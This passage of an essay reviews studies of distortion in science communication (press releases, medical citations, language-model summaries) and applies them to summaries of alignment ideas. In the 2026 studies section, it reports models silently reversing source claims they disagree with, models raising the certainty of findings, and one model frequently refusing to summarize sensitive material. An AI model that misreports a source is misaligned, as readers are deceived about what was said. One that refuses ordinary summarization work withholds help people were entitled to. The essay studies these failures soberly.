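News coverage hardly changed. Press releases assigned the new wording made the news 55% of the time, the same as the others. Those assigned the extra sentence made the news 53% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many control releases already had careful wording and press offices rejected many of the suggestions, so the groups differed less than planned. Also, in releases about experiments, the extra sentence said the design was good for showing cause and effect, so it was not a caveat.

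Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their final content, which loses the benefit of randomisation. When the release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20% of the news stories did too, compared with practically none when it didn't. Including a caveat in the release therefore seems necessary, though usually not sufficient, for it to reach readers.

Press offices do seem to have become more careful. During the trial, they used cautious wording more often than in the two years before it, even without prompting. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report the same trend in the title of their paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. ("Following" is a statement about timing, so it doesn't tell us whether the research caused the improvement.)

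### Citations in medical papers

Scientists also misreport each other's work. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims, verbatim or not, for which a paper cites a source. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and about 8% had major errors, in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error is "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

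The total includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a result that the review took from another source. The claim may be true, but the wrong people get the credit, as when someone attributes Strathern's slogan to Goodhart.

The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s, but Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. For 22 of the studies, they had to estimate how many quotations the researchers had checked. They left out studies of how people cite one particular paper because such studies risk selection bias. The alignment cases would have been left out for the same reason, since each follows one idea that people were already known to dispute.

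### Language models as summarizers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of them also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two experts marked whether each text contained a "generalized" conclusion, which could take any of three forms:

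- a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no "many" or "75%"
- a result in the present tense, where "was safe" becomes "is safe"
- a recommendation to do something

A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo weren't significantly broader than their sources, while the odds for LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries were 39 times as high as for the originals.

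Most models produced more summaries with generalized conclusions when asked to be accurate. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts contained one themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

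Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this resembles what happens when you tell people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation.

For the full articles, they also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is itself a slight exaggeration. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, the figure for the models would be:

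20 ÷ 80 × 4.85 = 1.21, or about 55%

That is less than three times as many. The comparison is also between models that had no particular instructions about their audience and specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers would probably have done worse than the *Journal Watch* authors, and the comparison didn't include Claude, the most faithful model family in the abstract test.

Developers have since replaced all ten models with newer ones, so this study does not show how current models perform. There is no known direct replication.

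### Studies from 2026

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models preserve how certain a text sounds. Five non-flagship models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then picked which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings when the models paraphrased them, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*.

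These figures include changes in both directions, but most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Errors accumulated in the medical task, where the Claude 4.5 model in the study had raised the certainty of 20% of the texts after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is relevant to ideas that reach people through a summary of a summary, although the scientific findings changed mostly in the first step.

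Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who compared 240 of the pairs agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human judge, though its judgments are not precise.

The two studies conflict on whether to use a *temperature* of 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalized conclusions at this setting and recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that picking text this way made summaries convey certainty less faithfully. The studies used different models and counted different errors, so both results may be right.

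Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious error in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made the opposite claim. A faithful summarizer should report both. For each model they calculated:

gap = % faithful when the model agrees − % faithful when it disagrees

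Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose family was the most faithful in the 2025 study. It reported as written only 66.7% of the claims it disagreed with. But this measure counts refusals as unfaithful, and they are a nuisance but don't give readers a false belief about the source. On sensitive subjects, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without saying so in only 1.3% of summaries.

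After a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of the claims it disagreed with on sensitive subjects, up from 6.2% before that stage. The documents were artificial, and few real papers present plainly false claims as the findings of a large study, so these percentages don't measure how often a reader would encounter such a reversal.

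Two smaller studies reached different conclusions about how often models add material of their own. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials on six criteria, from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the main problem, with an average score of 1.55. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what 50 scientific papers had contributed. They found 91.7% fully supported by the paper and the rest partly supported. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

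Some researchers have concluded that models now summarize better than people, partly because models' summaries contain fewer statements that aren't in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) objects that people more often add such statements on purpose, to give context, while models more often make them up. A study that counted all such statements as errors would include the mechanisms that Krakovna and colleagues openly added to their account of the sharp left turn.

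### Which kinds of loss these studies count

| Kind of loss | Closest thing that researchers have counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of claim | Stronger causal wording, lost hedges | Good |
| Conditions | Results about a sample or about animals applied to people in general | Good |
| Direction of the conclusion | Silent reversals | Artificial documents only |
| Status | Correlations reported as causes | Partial |
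| Distinctions between variants | Small factual mix-ups in citations | Very little |
| Referent | Citations of sources that don't mention the subject | Very little |
| Mechanism | Nothing | None |

The coding of causal claims records only whether a text says that wine causes cancer, not the mechanism. LongtermWiki's report on the sharp left turn replaced Soares's reason for expecting alignment to fail, yet it could have passed this part of every test above. Several of the studies also counted added advice, which doesn't fit any of the seven kinds well because it is an addition rather than a loss.

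Omissions are also hard to count. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for reading the literature should report how much they have removed and whether a reader could recover it. Such reporting would help with mechanisms, which short summaries often leave out altogether.

Most of these studies compare texts, but fidelity loss depends on what readers come to believe. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions, in different wordings, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and asked how they interpreted them. Laypeople took sentences like "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader still. A summary can therefore repeat a scientist's sentence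 word for word and still leave the public believing a broader claim than the scientist meant.

### From medicine to alignment

A medical abstract normally states who took part, what the researchers did to them and what happened, so a coder can check whether a summary includes each item. In an alignment post, a crucial condition may be in a footnote or a reply to a comment. Specialists also disagree about what the original posts claim, as Wentworth and Hubinger did over inner alignment. Two coders would probably agree less often on whether a summary of such a post is accurate than on whether it changed "might" to "does".

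The coding schemes would also miss many of the errors in summaries of alignment ideas. "Reward is not the optimization target" is already a present-tense claim about a whole category, so Peters and Chin-Yee's method counts it as generalized. A summary could therefore drop any number of Turner's conditions without being coded as an overgeneralization. The scale for causal claims also has no category for conjectures or theorems.

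In the 2026 study of disagreement, models altered claims mainly when they confidently believed otherwise. On contested political, historical and scientific questions, where they had no such belief, every model was at least 86.6% faithful when asked only for a summary. If this carries over to alignment ideas, a model might summarize an obscure new conjecture fairly well. But models have been trained on many copies of the popular version of the paperclip maximizer, and one that summarizes Bostrom's 2003 paper might add that version's careless order, which isn't in the paper. This is a guess, though it would be easy to test.
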